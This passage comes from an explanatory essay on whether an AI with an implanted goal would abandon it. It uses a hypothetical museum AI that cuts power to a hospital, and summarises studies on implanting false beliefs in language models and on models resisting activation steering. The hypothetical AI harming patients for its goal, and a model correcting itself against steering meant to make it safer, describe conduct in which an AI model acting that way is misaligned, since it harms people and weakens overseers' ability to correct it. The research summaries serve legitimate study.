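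She also uses a test of reasons-responsiveness from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to do something else and act on it. She thinks that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. But the museum's AI could pass this test and still cut off the hospital, because it might not respond to the right reasons. It might change its plan if it learned that the traps would overheat and destroy the moths, but never for the sake of a patient.

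In the bottom-right cell of the table, the AI gives up its goal although it had no reason to. It might do this because it learned from human writing, in which people often change their minds after hearing about suffering. Its designers might be glad of this if the implanted goal was bad, but if it was good, they should worry that somebody could talk the AI out of it with a moving story. People who want an AI to be able to abandon a mistaken goal have to accept some risk that it will abandon a sound one.

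### What happens to edited and steered models?

No existing experiment needs to involve a moth-loving machine to be relevant here. Researchers have changed what language models represent and watched whether the models put it right. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

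- telling the model the false fact in its instructions
- editing the model's internals directly
- training the model on 40,000 computer-written documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Direct editing consistently worked badly. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, so the model had no coherent belief. This is some evidence against the first step of the argument, since direct editing is the method closest to Wentworth's proposal and a fact about cakes is presumably simpler than a final goal. But the result applies to one editing technique, and Wentworth was imagining much better tools.

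The beliefs that came from documents were much harder to shift. The model mostly kept them when the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. It also mostly kept them through a four-turn debate with another model, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. The exceptions were the most outrageous claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

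Slocum and colleagues also implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They then lengthened its reasoning to up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), beyond which the model only repeated itself. None of the methods they used to lengthen the reasoning consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one case, the model's reasoning included 350°F as common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

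Reasoning could expose an implanted false fact because the fact clashes with other things the model knows. If extra reasoning seldom removes a false fact, we might expect it to be even less likely to remove a final goal that clashes with nothing. However, the researchers suspect that current training doesn't encourage models to criticise their deeply held beliefs. If so, an implanted goal could last because the AI never questions it, even though a sound deliberative route to rejecting it exists. The argument's conclusion would then be true, but its fourth step would be false. The researchers also note that they implanted only isolated factual beliefs, whereas many uses in AI safety may call for normative beliefs or whole systems of belief.

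McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked at whether models correct themselves during steering, which means adding a pattern to a network's internal activity as it runs. They asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and throughout each answer they boosted an internal feature linked to an unrelated topic. They set the strength of the boost so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model then scored each answer and noted whether the steered model had openly stopped and started again.

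Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and did better. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 answers without steering included a restart. In one case, the researchers boosted a feature for body positions, and the model began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, which scored 75, up from 0 for the first attempt. The second answer still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

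Reading its own off-topic words is enough to make the model start again, so these corrections don't show that it sensed the interference. The researchers gave the model the beginnings of steered answers and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

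The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how well the model stayed on topic under steering, using 447 of the corrected answers. With no text to continue, it scored 8.7. When they gave it an equally long piece of on-topic text to continue, it scored 30.4, but its own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement. The correction itself may have provided more useful words, or it may have triggered an internal process that resists the steering.

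The researchers also got the model to correct itself more often by instructing it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The share of answers in which it restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such resistance could protect a model against attackers but also interfere with steering meant to make it safer, because the model can't tell harmful steering from helpful steering.

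A steered topic resembles an implanted goal in that both come from outside and change what the system produces. But steering left the model with the user's question about probability, and a page about body positions is a bad answer to it. The argument's third step was therefore false in this case, because the interference hadn't touched the question, which still counted against the new topic. An implanted final goal would change what counts as a mistake. If engineers had made the model care only about body positions, answering the probability question would be the mistake, and the model would say "Wait, I made a mistake!" before returning to body positions.
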